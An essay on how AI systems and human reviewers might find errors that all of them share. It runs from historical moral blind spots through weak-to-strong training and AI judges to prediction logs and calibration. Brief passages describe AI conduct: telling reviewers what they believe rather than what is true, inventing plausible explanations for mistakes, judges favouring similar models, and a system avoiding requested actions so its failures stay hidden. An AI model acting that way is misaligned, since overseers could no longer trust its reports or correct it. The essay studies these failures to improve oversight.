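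Williams's argument resembles Stanford's argument about unconceived scientific theories. But experiments can show that a later theory predicts better than an earlier one, whereas Williams is judging the Romans by modern values when he counts them as mistaken. Any society whose values differ from its ancestors' will think its ancestors were wrong, even if its values have become worse. The historical record therefore supports his conclusion only if we also assume, as most readers will, that practices such as slavery really are wrong.

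Williams's second argument is that there are many ways to go wrong. Suppose someone is 95% confident that abortion is not a moral catastrophe, 95% confident that the high rate of imprisonment is not one, and so on for 15 independent questions. The chance of being right about all of them is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. He thinks the true figure is lower, because a full list would be much longer.

The chance of at least one mistake depends on how the possible mistakes are related. It is 5% if all 15 beliefs come from one moral outlook and are either all correct or all mistaken, and 75% if no two of them could be mistaken at once.

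Prison, abortion and the treatment of animals all have prominent critics whose work a model can read, so most of Williams's examples are not collective blind spots. He does offer one possibility that few people have considered, which is that a dominant mind in one half of the brain might give orders to a second mind in the other half through the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerves that connects them. If so, the United States could contain 300 million slaves whom nobody has tried to help. But philosophers and neurologists had already written about two minds in one body, so a model can read about this possibility too.

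### What could correct a moral error?

A moral error might never cause the failed prediction that is supposed to expose it. For example, an AI system managing a sugar plantation in 1800 could get better at running it by learning from every failed prediction about harvests, prices and deaths, without ever receiving a sign that slavery is wrong.

The two-worlds argument also applies differently to moral errors, because philosophers generally accept that two worlds cannot differ only in whether slavery is wrong. Some other difference would have to explain it. That makes a moral error more like a mathematical error than like ignorance of a pulsar, since a reader may already have all the information needed to correct it. But ethics has no agreed test comparable to proof in mathematics.

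Some moral errors rest on factual errors, which evidence can expose. Williams compares two people who advocate killing all Jews. One thinks this would be just punishment for rejecting Jesus, while the other believes that Jews are conspiring to overthrow civilisation. Evidence could refute the conspiracy theory, but it's hard to see what evidence would refute the first belief. Evidence can also show people that a principle they already hold applies to a new case. If it is wrong to kill self-aware beings unnecessarily, finding out that dolphins are self-aware and that certain nets kill them gives people a reason to change how they fish. AI systems that make measurements could help correct such errors. But refuting a factual belief may change little if people adopted it to justify an existing hatred.

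Reasoning about consistency needs no new measurements. In 1852 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery, told an audience celebrating American independence that slavery contradicted the nation's founding principles. A text-only model could make the same kind of argument, because people had written down both the principles and the practice. But exposing a contradiction does not show which belief to give up, as is also true of a proof checker. The philosopher Don Marquis argued that if it is wrong to kill an unconscious person who would later wake up, it is also wrong to kill an embryo that would later become conscious. Some readers conclude that abortion is wrong, and others that the principle about unconscious people needs restating.

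Douglass also knew from experience what slavery was like. On a third view, people discover moral errors by listening to those the errors harm. This is a particular problem for a model trained on text, because those people may have written little. Several American states, for example, made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read. A system that could talk to the people affected by a practice would learn things the books of the time left out. But animals cannot describe their treatment. Americans slaughter about 100 million pigs a year, which Williams thinks could be a catastrophe even if a pig is only a hundredth as conscious as a person. Testimony also has no effect on listeners who believe the speaker's suffering doesn't matter.

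Finally, there may be no moral facts for a whole society to miss. Williams wrote for readers who believe such facts exist, and he accepts that his argument fails if they don't. He thinks they do exist, because even a sincere Nazi acted terribly. Someone who denies moral facts can still say that a society breaks its own principles or does things it will later regret, but not that it is wrong in a way none of its members would recognise however much they learned.

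### Values learned from text and ratings

Text-only training gives a model the values of the people who wrote its training text, which is why talkie's moral judgements reflect the period before 1931. Fine-tuning on human ratings can make the majority's values more dominant. As an invented example, suppose 95% of a society's writers defend a practice and 5% condemn it, and a model trained on their text answers questions about it in the same proportions. If raters are split the same way, a second model trained on their choices will typically score the defence higher than the condemnation by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94.

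Fine-tuning then raises the odds of the higher-scoring answer. In the ideal case,

new odds = old odds × e^(score difference / β),

where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With β = 1, the odds in favour of the defence rise from 19:1 to 361:1, and the share of answers that condemn the practice falls from 5% to about 0.3%. The minority view survives text-only training, then nearly vanishes when the developers try to make the model more helpful. Recruiting raters from among the people the practice harms could reverse this effect, but the developers would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

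### What people would want if they knew more

One proposal is to build AI systems that do not treat people's present values as final. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggests that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instructions without helping him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known.

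Yudkowsky wants to extend this reasoning to everyone alive. The AI would predict how people's wishes would develop as they learned, reflected and talked to one another, and act where those wishes agreed. He thinks it should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. He hopes this would reveal in advance which of our normal practices will horrify later generations, and mentions caging chimpanzees and sending children to school as possible examples.

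To justify this approach, he imagines terrorists who are building a superintelligent AI and sincerely fear making a mistake. He would not expect them to accept his values, so he looks for advice general enough to free them from their own deepest errors, and then follows it himself. This addresses collective blind spots because the advice has to work for someone who doesn't know what the error is.

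The proposal combines the first three ways of correcting a moral error. Knowing more would remove factual mistakes, thinking faster would expose contradictions, and growing up together would let people hear from those they harm. The main objection is that an error could remain after all three. Fred already wanted the diamond, so one fact was enough to correct him. If someone doesn't care about the people he harms, learning more about them may only help him harm them more efficiently.

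Yudkowsky says that the AI has to start from people's present judgement of wisdom, because it can learn what "wiser" means only from that. A priest and a physicist might recommend very different educations to someone who wanted to become wiser, and those educations might lead the person to want different things. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting and becoming chief, with a computer scientist who wonders whether a pattern in a mathematical simulation will eventually die out. Education may have created the computer scientist's wish to know this instead of revealing a wish that was already there.

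Yudkowsky acknowledges much of this. He calls it "a real possibility" that a selfish 80% of humanity would still outvote a kinder 20% after extrapolation. He would also start with humans alone and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees, so if humans are wrong about who matters, those they exclude could have no say in correcting the error. As a safeguard, he considers a "Last Judge", who would review the predicted outcome and could only approve or stop it. But he points out that even most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge from that period might have rejected a better future because of a widely shared moral error.

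The essay does not explain how to build such a system, and Yudkowsky called parts of it obsolete before he finished it. It is most useful as a clear statement of what correcting a shared moral error would require.

### Training models on nine centuries of text

Researchers could, in principle, use past moral changes to test whether a system can anticipate moral change. For *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022. For each of nine centuries, they further trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3 on that century's text to stand in for its people. They measured each model's values with about 5,000 questions, such as whether being a team player is more important than expressing oneself, and summarised the answers as 19 numbers.

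They then set three tasks for an AI system that learns from the stand-ins one century at a time. The system has to follow the stand-ins' changing values in the first task and predict the values of later centuries in the second. In the third, the stand-ins also learn from the system's output, so each influences the other, and the test is whether the stand-ins' values still develop as they did historically.

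One approach to these tasks was to fit the system to each century's preferences as they arrived. Another was to project the trend in those preferences forward. The researchers combined both approaches with two ways of fine-tuning on preferences: the usual one, known as RLHF, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no second model to score answers. These are the best scores for each combination:

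| Task (maximum score) | Fitting: RLHF / DPO | Projecting: RLHF / DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Follow (8) | 4.28 / 7.03 | 6.75 / 6.95 |
| Predict (45) | 23.25 / 31.68 | 29.49 / 31.33 |
| Influence each other (45) | 38.65 / 36.65 | failed / 38.96 |

Projecting the trend did not reliably help, and a method that made no forecast scored best on prediction. Qiu and colleagues call the results "merely exploratory", and they ran these tests only on the smaller models, which have eight billion parameters.

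The high scores are also hard to interpret, because models with quite different values could still score well. Each score is a sum of cosine similarities, which measure how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. These similarities cannot be negative here, because the numbers describing a model's values come from adding probabilities.

The stand-ins are not vintage models either, because Llama 3 had already learned from modern text, and another modern model had cleaned the historical documents and translated them into modern English. The researchers found that the stand-ins had limited ability to reflect historical values, and acknowledged that the collection lacks cultural diversity.

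Even a better version of the experiment would reward a system for predicting what later people believed, which assumes that later values are better. It also couldn't correct twenty-first-century values, because we have no later ones to compare them with. Extrapolating a trend also can't easily produce a new moral idea. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI systems could work on moral philosophy instead, partly because extrapolation may only strengthen concepts that people already have.

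### When users learn from the model

An error could become harder to correct if people adopt a model's values and developers then train the next model on data from those people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that this feedback will eventually make a population confident in false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

They support this with a mathematical model in which one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate a number. Each person keeps taking accurate but noisy measurements. The AI combines everyone's beliefs, and everyone then updates on its answer without realising that it already includes their own opinion. If *a* is the weight the AI gives each person's belief and *b* is the weight each person gives the AI's, the group settles on a false value when

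(*N* − 1)*ab* > 1.

With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the left side is 4. Each time old evidence passes from the people to the AI and back, it counts four times as much as before. The early measurements, with their random errors, soon outweigh all the later ones. This challenges the idea that contact with the world will correct shared errors, because everyone in the model has that contact and the error persists.

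But the result depends heavily on the weights. If the AI takes an average of people's beliefs, so that its weights add up to 1, then *a* = 1/(*N* − 1) and the condition becomes *b* > 1, which means people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each individual less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking could counteract the feedback.

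In one simulation, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano played both 100 people and an authority they repeatedly consulted about four controversial topics. The authority could see everyone's beliefs. In every case the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. This is weak evidence about people, since the researchers instructed the simulated people to consult the authority and told them how much to trust it.

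Qiu and colleagues measured how varied real users' concepts were in about 838,000 conversations with OpenAI models over roughly a year, concentrating on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one. When they examined the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures suggested that new versions reduced variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

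The researchers do not know why the drops happened, and they call for randomised experiments. Users might have brought different tasks to the new versions. People who discuss a narrower range of topics may still disagree about them, and any views they share may be correct. The study shows a pattern that feedback could produce, but it doesn't show that users have adopted false or harmful beliefs.

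If the feedback does exist, it is especially worrying for values. In the mathematical model, people who trusted the AI less would eventually find the right number by measuring it. They could not correct a shared moral error by measurement, so they would depend more on dissenters and on being able to change course. Williams illustrates the danger with the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861 to try to prevent a civil war. It would have permanently denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery, but too few states ratified it. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they might turn out to be wrong. Developers who are confident in the values they give an AI system have the same reason to make sure that people can change those values.

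## How could anyone tell a discovery from a mistake?

An AI system that contradicts nearly every expert is usually wrong, but occasionally it is right. A system that blamed ulcers on bacteria in 1950, for example, would have been right. Reviewers who share the experts' belief can't tell a discovery from a mistake by judgement alone, because both look like errors to them. They need a test that could show their own belief is wrong.

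### A thousand disagreements

A *consensus disagreement* is an answer from a system that differs from what informed people accept. In an invented example, a system produces 1,000 of these, of which 20 are discoveries and 980 are mistakes.

Reviewers accept 30% of the 20 discoveries and 10% of the 980 mistakes, so they pass 6 discoveries along with 98 mistakes. They judge 888 of the 1,000 answers correctly. Someone who rejected every answer without reading it would judge 980 correctly but miss all 20 discoveries.

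The 30% could also be the average of two very different rates. Perhaps the reviewers accept 55% of the 10 discoveries that fill gaps where they had no firm opinion, but only 5% of the 10 that contradict something they believe. Almost all the discoveries they accept would then be of the first kind. They may be less likely to accept a true answer that contradicts their beliefs than to accept an ordinary mistake.

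Testing a claim by its outcome works better. For a claim about ulcers, researchers might treat some patients with antibiotics and count how many relapse. If such a test passes 90% of the discoveries and 5% of the mistakes, 18 discoveries and 49 mistakes remain. Repeating it independently on those 67 claims leaves about 16 discoveries and two or three mistakes.

The odds of a discovery start at 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The reviewers multiply those odds by 3 (30% divided by 10%), one test multiplies them by 18, and two independent tests multiply them by 18 × 18 = 324.

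The second test helps this much only if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose that half the time the second test reproduces the first result because both used the same faulty instrument or the same unusual patients. A mistake that passed the first test then has a 52.5% chance of passing the second, instead of 5%.

| Check | Discoveries that pass | Mistakes that pass | Discoveries as a share of passes |
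|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Reviewers | 6 | 98 | 6% |
| One test by outcome | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Two tests, fully independent | 16 | 2 or 3 | 87% |
| Two tests, half dependent | 17 | 26 | 40% |
| Two tests, fully dependent | 18 | 49 | 27% |

The early studies of hormone therapy were partly dependent repeats, because the same difference in women's habits could mislead them all.

Nobody knows what share of real disagreements are discoveries, and the share surely depends on what the system contradicts. Faulty tests explained most of the models' apparent errors in physics, but other physicists could recognise those faults. The share is presumably far lower for beliefs that a whole profession has examined and still holds. If only 2 of the 1,000 disagreements were discoveries, two independent tests would leave about 1.6 discoveries and 2.5 mistakes, so a third test would be needed.

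### What approval teaches a model

Fine-tuning a model on these reviewers' verdicts would lead it to make fewer discoveries. The reviewers reject 14 of the 20 discoveries, and training would make answers like those less likely. It would also make answers like the 104 they accept more likely, and 98 of those are mistakes.

Training on reviewers' approval can teach a model to repeat their mistakes, even when the reviewers are careful and nearly always right. Suppose they hold the correct belief on 98 of 100 questions and approve an answer whenever it matches what they believe. A model that answers every question correctly gets 98 approvals, while one that predicts the reviewers' opinions and repeats them gets 100. The truthful model doesn't get more approval on any question, so training favours the other one. Recruiting more reviewers with the same beliefs would not help.

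In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) call this failure the "human simulator", following earlier theoretical work by Christiano and others. A model that fails this way might still represent the correct answer internally, but training would have stopped it from stating that answer, so people would have to recover it from the model's internal representations.

### Strong students with weak teachers

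Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, wanted to know whether a capable model really does copy the errors of a less capable judge. They used a small model in place of the human judge:

1. They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples. It got some of them wrong.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to find out how well it could do.

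They then calculated how much of the gap between teacher and ceiling the student had closed:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

In one experiment with photographs, an old image network labelled 56.6% correctly. A stronger network reached 64.2% when trained on those labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. With the old network's labels, the stronger network therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 percentage points over the old one, or about 42%.

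The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, which are long out of date. On standard language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half of the gap. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, usually recovering about 10% of the gap. Developers rely on this task when they fine-tune models on human approval.

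So the students copied some of their teachers' errors, but not all of them. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. When the student was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the teacher's mistakes.

The kind of error mattered most. In one test, Burns and colleagues set up the student so that it could reproduce the teacher's decisions almost perfectly, and it improved very little on the teacher. When they replaced the teacher's errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they instead kept the teacher's errors and added random ones, the student recovered roughly the teacher's original accuracy. It had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, much as Krestnikov's small models did with false rules in mathematics.

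More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, even though training rewarded them for copying. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to human teachers. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing but few small-model mistakes, so it may imitate human mistakes much more easily. That training text also contained human-level answers to these tasks, which may have made it artificially easy for the student to outperform a weak teacher.

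They also tried rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method works if the student already has a better answer than its teacher. If the student has learned the same false belief from its training text, rewarding confidence would only strengthen that belief.

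### Which errors the student inherits

Later theoretical work explains when a student filters out its teacher's errors. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, identify three ways a student can surpass its teacher. It can compensate for the teacher's overfitting, have built-in tendencies that suit the task better, or combine easy features learned from the teacher with harder ones from its own earlier training. But *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the student's accuracy and calibration depend on the teacher's, and that too much training on the teacher's labels makes the student overfit to them.

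*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) states the problem most clearly, but proves it only for simple linear students. A student inherits the errors that it can represent and may filter out the rest. In one example, two cases differ only in whether the student can represent the teachers' largest error. The student's error is 6 if it can and 3 if it can't, but the teachers' average squared error is 5 in both cases, so judging teachers by their accuracy would not distinguish them.

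The errors that humans share are among those a model trained on human text is most likely to learn. For example, such a model can accurately represent the belief that acid causes ulcers, because it has learned to predict the writing of thousands of people who held it.

A teacher can also be systematically wrong about only some cases. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, use the example of telling cows from camels. Cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model may learn to rely on the background. In their theory, a student with enough examples always surpasses its teacher if unusual backgrounds are equally common in the teacher's training data and in the examples the teacher labels for the student. If the proportions differ, the student can fail to surpass the teacher even with unlimited examples, and its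 advantage tends to shrink as the difference grows.

The proposed remedy is to train the student again on the examples where it is most confident. This substantially improved results on several sets of images without anyone having to identify the unusual backgrounds. But in the theory, both models can represent the right answer, and the teacher learned from labels that were wrong only at random. A medical model whose labels came from one group of patients might resemble this case, but a model whose teachers all held the same false theory would not.

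### Do two judges make the same mistakes?

The usual remedy for fallible reviewers is a second opinion. Suppose a second panel accepts discoveries and mistakes at the same rates as the first and judges them independently. If both panels must approve an answer, about 2 discoveries and 10 mistakes pass. Discoveries rise from 6% to about 16% of accepted answers, but the panels together reject about 18 of the 20 discoveries. If the panels share the same beliefs, the second adds almost nothing.

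It is therefore useful to measure whether two judges err together. Two good judges will agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so the measure has to allow for that. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use *error consistency*:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Here, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). A score of 0 means they agree as often as they would by chance, and a score of 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same questions.

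In an invented example, two judges each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about 10 questions and would agree on about 820. If they are instead both wrong on 60, they agree on 920, and their error consistency is (0.92 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.56.

Geirhos and colleagues tested people and image-recognition networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They measured how much the errors of each pair overlapped, with 0 meaning no more than chance. Pairs of people averaged 0.33. A standard network and one modelled on the brain scored 0.71 with each other, but each scored only about 0.07 with people. A network could therefore have given a person an almost independent second opinion, but its opinion would have added much less to that of the other network. Those networks learned from photographs,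 and language models trained on human writing may well make errors more like people's.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adapts error consistency to language models with two changes. It counts two models as disagreeing when they give different wrong answers, which error consistency counts as agreement. It also uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options, so a model split 51% to 49% hardly differs from one split 49% to 51%.

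Their formula has the same form. Observed agreement is the average chance, across the questions, that two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree by chance. If two models each give the right option a probability of 70% on questions with four options, the expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.3)/3 = 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.76, the similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

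Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions, without giving the judges the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of that correlation is legitimate, because more accurate models tend to be more similar to good judges. But after adjusting for accuracy, the researchers still found correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% for a larger Llama model from Meta. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model got 51% right and the small Qwen model got 41%.

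Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, student models also improved more when their errors differed from their teacher's. A weaker version of this relationship remained after the researchers adjusted for the gap in accuracy. A less accurate judge can therefore be useful if it has learned different things. But like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They acknowledge that their results are correlations, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without making it worse.

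Both measures have a serious weakness here because they need an answer key to calculate each judge's accuracy. If the key contains the shared error, two judges who repeat it both count as right, and their agreement looks like skill. The measures can detect only shared errors that somebody has already identified, although finding these is a reason to suspect that the judges share others.

### Asking a model to check its own work

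A model that reviews its own answers is the least independent judge. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested how much it matters whether an error appears to be the model's own. The same error was inserted either into the user's message or into the model's partly written reply, which the model then continued. If a model corrected "1 + 1 = 3" in the user's message but not in its own reply, missing knowledge could not explain the failure.

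He measured the difference as

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message).

On average, 14 open models without special training in reasoning were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was their own than when it was the user's. This is a relative drop, not the share of errors that the models missed. A model that reached the right answer 60% of the time when the error was the user's would do so only about 21% of the time when the error was its own.

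Part of the problem is a habit that developers can train away. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the drop by 89.3% on average. Tsui found that ordinary fine-tuning examples almost never show someone making a mistake and then correcting it. When he trained one small model on 5,306 examples that included corrections, the drop shrank by 76%. Reasoning models, whose training involves many such corrections, showed little or no drop, so this weakness is probably less serious in the leading systems of 2026.

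But Tsui inserted those errors himself, and many were obvious. When he attributed models' naturally occurring errors to a user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known how to correct some of the rest, and the same would be true of an error that all humans share. If a model has learned from its training text that acid causes ulcers, it has no reason to object to that claim, whoever appears to have made it. It might even "correct" an answer that mentioned bacteria, so repeated self-review could remove rare discoveries along with ordinary mistakes.

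### Checks that need no answer key

People can find some errors without an answer key by checking whether a system's answers contradict one another. Goel and colleagues recommend such consistency checks for AI judges and cite work by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr on using them to evaluate superhuman models. Suppose a model gives a 2% probability that bacteria cause most ulcers, but a 10% probability that antibiotics would cure most ulcers by killing the bacteria that cause them. The second claim implies the first, so it cannot be more probable. We can tell that at least one of the numbers is wrong without knowing what causes ulcers.

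Reviewers can also check whether a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded, or whether the probabilities it gives for an event and its opposite add up to 100%. These checks work even when the model has far more knowledge than its reviewers. In the example of the 1,000 disagreements, suppose that 90% of the discoveries and 40% of the mistakes pass a set of consistency checks. Reviewers would then need to test only 410 answers by outcome. If the consistency checks and the outcome test fail independently, about 16 discoveries and 20 mistakes would pass both. Discoveries would then make up 45% of the remaining answers, compared with 27% after the outcome test alone.

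But a failed check, like a contradiction between moral principles, doesn't show which belief to give up. The ulcer model could resolve its contradiction by raising its estimate for bacteria, or by lowering its estimate for antibiotics, making its answers consistent but wrong. A model that has found something new may also fail at first because its answers to related questions still reflect the old theory, so discarding every inconsistent answer would discard some discoveries.

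Training a model to be consistent is also a poor substitute for training it on correct answers. Burns and colleagues had their student models rephrase each question and penalised them for answering the two versions differently, but this did not improve accuracy on the language tasks they tried.

The main limitation is that a false theory can be consistent. A model that treats acid as the only cause of ulcers can give probabilities that add up correctly and recommend treatments that follow from that theory. Comparing several judges has the same limitation. Suppose three thermometers read 21, 22 and 23 degrees. They can't all be right, but the differences between them would be the same if the true temperature were 22 or if it were 19 and a shared error added three degrees to each reading. Li and Cai make the general argument that no amount of data about where judges disagree can reveal an error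 they all share. This is the two-worlds argument applied to judges.

Correct answers to a few well-chosen questions can distinguish a discovery from a mistake. In Li and Cai's theory, the number of answers needed to choose between teachers depends on how much the teachers' disagreements leave unresolved, not on how complex the student is. One reading from an accurate thermometer would expose a constant error in the other three. A trial that cleared the infection and counted relapses could similarly expose the error about ulcers, provided that someone thought a bacterial explanation was worth testing.

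## What would monitoring a system's mistakes in the world involve?

Monitoring an AI system's mistakes can show which accepted beliefs are worth testing. A system that acts in the world makes predictions all the time, and a failed prediction may point to a belief nobody had thought to question. People will notice this only if they record the right things beforehand.

### A log of predictions

For each action, the procedure would go roughly like this:

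1. The system states what it expects to happen, how probable it thinks that is, and why.
2. People who know the subject state their own probability, without seeing the system's.
3. The system acts.
4. An instrument that the system does not control records what happened.
5. Someone scores both forecasts by the same rule.
6. Once the log is long enough, analysts look for groups of predictions that failed more often than the forecasters expected.

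People have to make their forecasts before the outcome is known, because those who know how something turned out tend to remember having expected it. The system's reasons matter because a failed prediction corrects a belief only if somebody connects the failure to that belief. But a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) warns that language models can invent plausible explanations for absurd mistakes. It is safer to treat a stated reason as a hypothesis and ask what else it predicts.

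An independent instrument is not enough if the question is badly worded. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra attempt open problems in geometric analysis, which studies shapes using calculus. Two of its solutions took advantage of conditions missing from the questions. They correctly answered the questions as written, but not the ones mathematicians had meant to ask, so the researchers excluded them.

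Each entry in the log has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the system and the people were each right or wrong. If both were right, there is little to learn. If only the system was wrong, it probably made an ordinary mistake that people already know how to correct. If only the people were wrong, the system may have discovered something or been lucky. Either way, the result does not depend on reviewers who might reject a discovery because it contradicts their beliefs.

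The best sign of a shared error is a prediction that both the system and human forecasters got wrong, especially if they gave the same reason. The system probably learned the mistaken belief from people's writing. Without the human forecasts, the mistake would look like an ordinary AI failure, and developers might try to fix it by training the system on more of the textbooks that contain the error.

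### Scoring five predictions

A *proper scoring rule* is a way of marking forecasts that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they really believe. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) names the Brier score as the most common measure for such forecasts. It is the average of

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

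To see why the rule is proper, suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* but states *p*. The expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. Leaving out the square would spoil this. If the penalty were just the distance between *p* and *o*, a forecaster who believed 80% would do best by claiming 100%.

As an invented example, suppose an AI system manages a greenhouse, and that growers and their textbooks all blame leaf curl on dry soil. Its log contains five predictions:

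| Prediction | System | Growers | Happened? | System's penalty | Growers' penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds in bed A sprout within ten days | 90% | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Extra water stops leaf curl in bed B | 80% | 80% | No | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| A new fertiliser raises the yield of bed C | 20% | 70% | No | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| The first fruit is ripe by 1 June | 70% | 30% | No | 0.49 | 0.09 |
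| Extra water stops leaf curl in bed D | 90% | 80% | No | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| **Brier score (average)** | | | | **0.398** | **0.374** |

Both did worse than someone who always said 50%, mostly because of the two predictions about leaf curl. Without those, the system would have scored 0.18 and the growers about 0.20. Only the growers were wrong about the fertiliser, and only the system was wrong about the fruit.

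Two failures prove very little, since an event with an 80% probability should fail to happen one time in five. Suppose instead that the system waters 20 beds, giving each treatment an 80% chance of success, and 12 of them fail. If the 80% were right and the beds were independent, 12 or more failures would occur only about once in 10,000 trials. Analysts searching a long log need a strict standard like this. If they examined 100 groups of 20 such predictions and flagged every group with at least eight failures, they would expect about three false alarms even if every forecast were perfectly calibrated.

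The Brier score also depends on how predictable the events are. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that when most events turn out the same way, a forecaster can score well by always giving the overall frequency. Only one of the five greenhouse events happened, so someone who knew nothing about plants could have forecast 20% every time and scored 0.16, better than both the system and the growers.

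A log may not reveal a false theory if people have learned to predict accurately despite it. A doctor who had seen many ulcers return could have predicted relapses well while still blaming acid. To expose the error, somebody would have had to make a prediction that depended on the theory, such as that antibiotics would make no difference. A system could therefore use a small part of its budget to try cheap, safe actions that the accepted theory says will do nothing. Most would do nothing, but these actions test the theory most directly.

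### The incompetence gap

Richard Juggins, who argued that agents become capable by acting and failing, uses the term "incompetence gap" for the distance between what a system attempts and what it can do reliably. Greater ability does not close the gap, because there is always a harder problem to attempt. He therefore expects even a superintelligent system to make mistakes, some of them on tasks no human could attempt.

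Juggins thinks calibration is hardest at the edge of a system's ability. This is plausible, since a system has many past results to learn from on routine tasks and few on tasks it can only just manage. It would also make monitoring harder, because the system's stated confidence would be least reliable on difficult new tasks, which are more likely than routine ones to test a doubtful belief.

Juggins also doubts that people would be able to recognise the errors of a superintelligent system. A log partly addresses this, because people can compare predictions with measurements without following the system's reasoning. But it cannot help if the first failure is a disaster. Juggins also raises the possibility that a system aware of such dangers would become reluctant to do some of what people ask. Its log might then contain few failures because it avoided the actions that could have revealed its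 errors.

### How well do models judge their own chances?

The best-known early result is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before fine-tuning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options in a multiple-choice test closely matched how often those options were correct. After fine-tuning, the match was much worse.

The training methods may explain this. The −ln *p* penalty for next-word prediction is itself a proper scoring rule, but training on people's preferences lacks this property. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of a small Mistral model. The original and a version fine-tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version also trained with direct preference optimisation was significantly miscalibrated.

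Developers now rarely publish calibration results. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found none. They describe the check as an illustration, not a complete survey.

Outside tests of whether models' confidence matches their accuracy have had mixed results. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the ordinary version of the test and mildly overconfident in a version that buried the evidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that only a person who had been in a particular place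 could answer. The two best models had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Five of the 15 scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among the four options and stating 25% confidence each time.

A model that does well on one kind of question may be unable to judge its own reliability on another. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether an answer was correct or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Stated confidence mostly reflected which model was answering.

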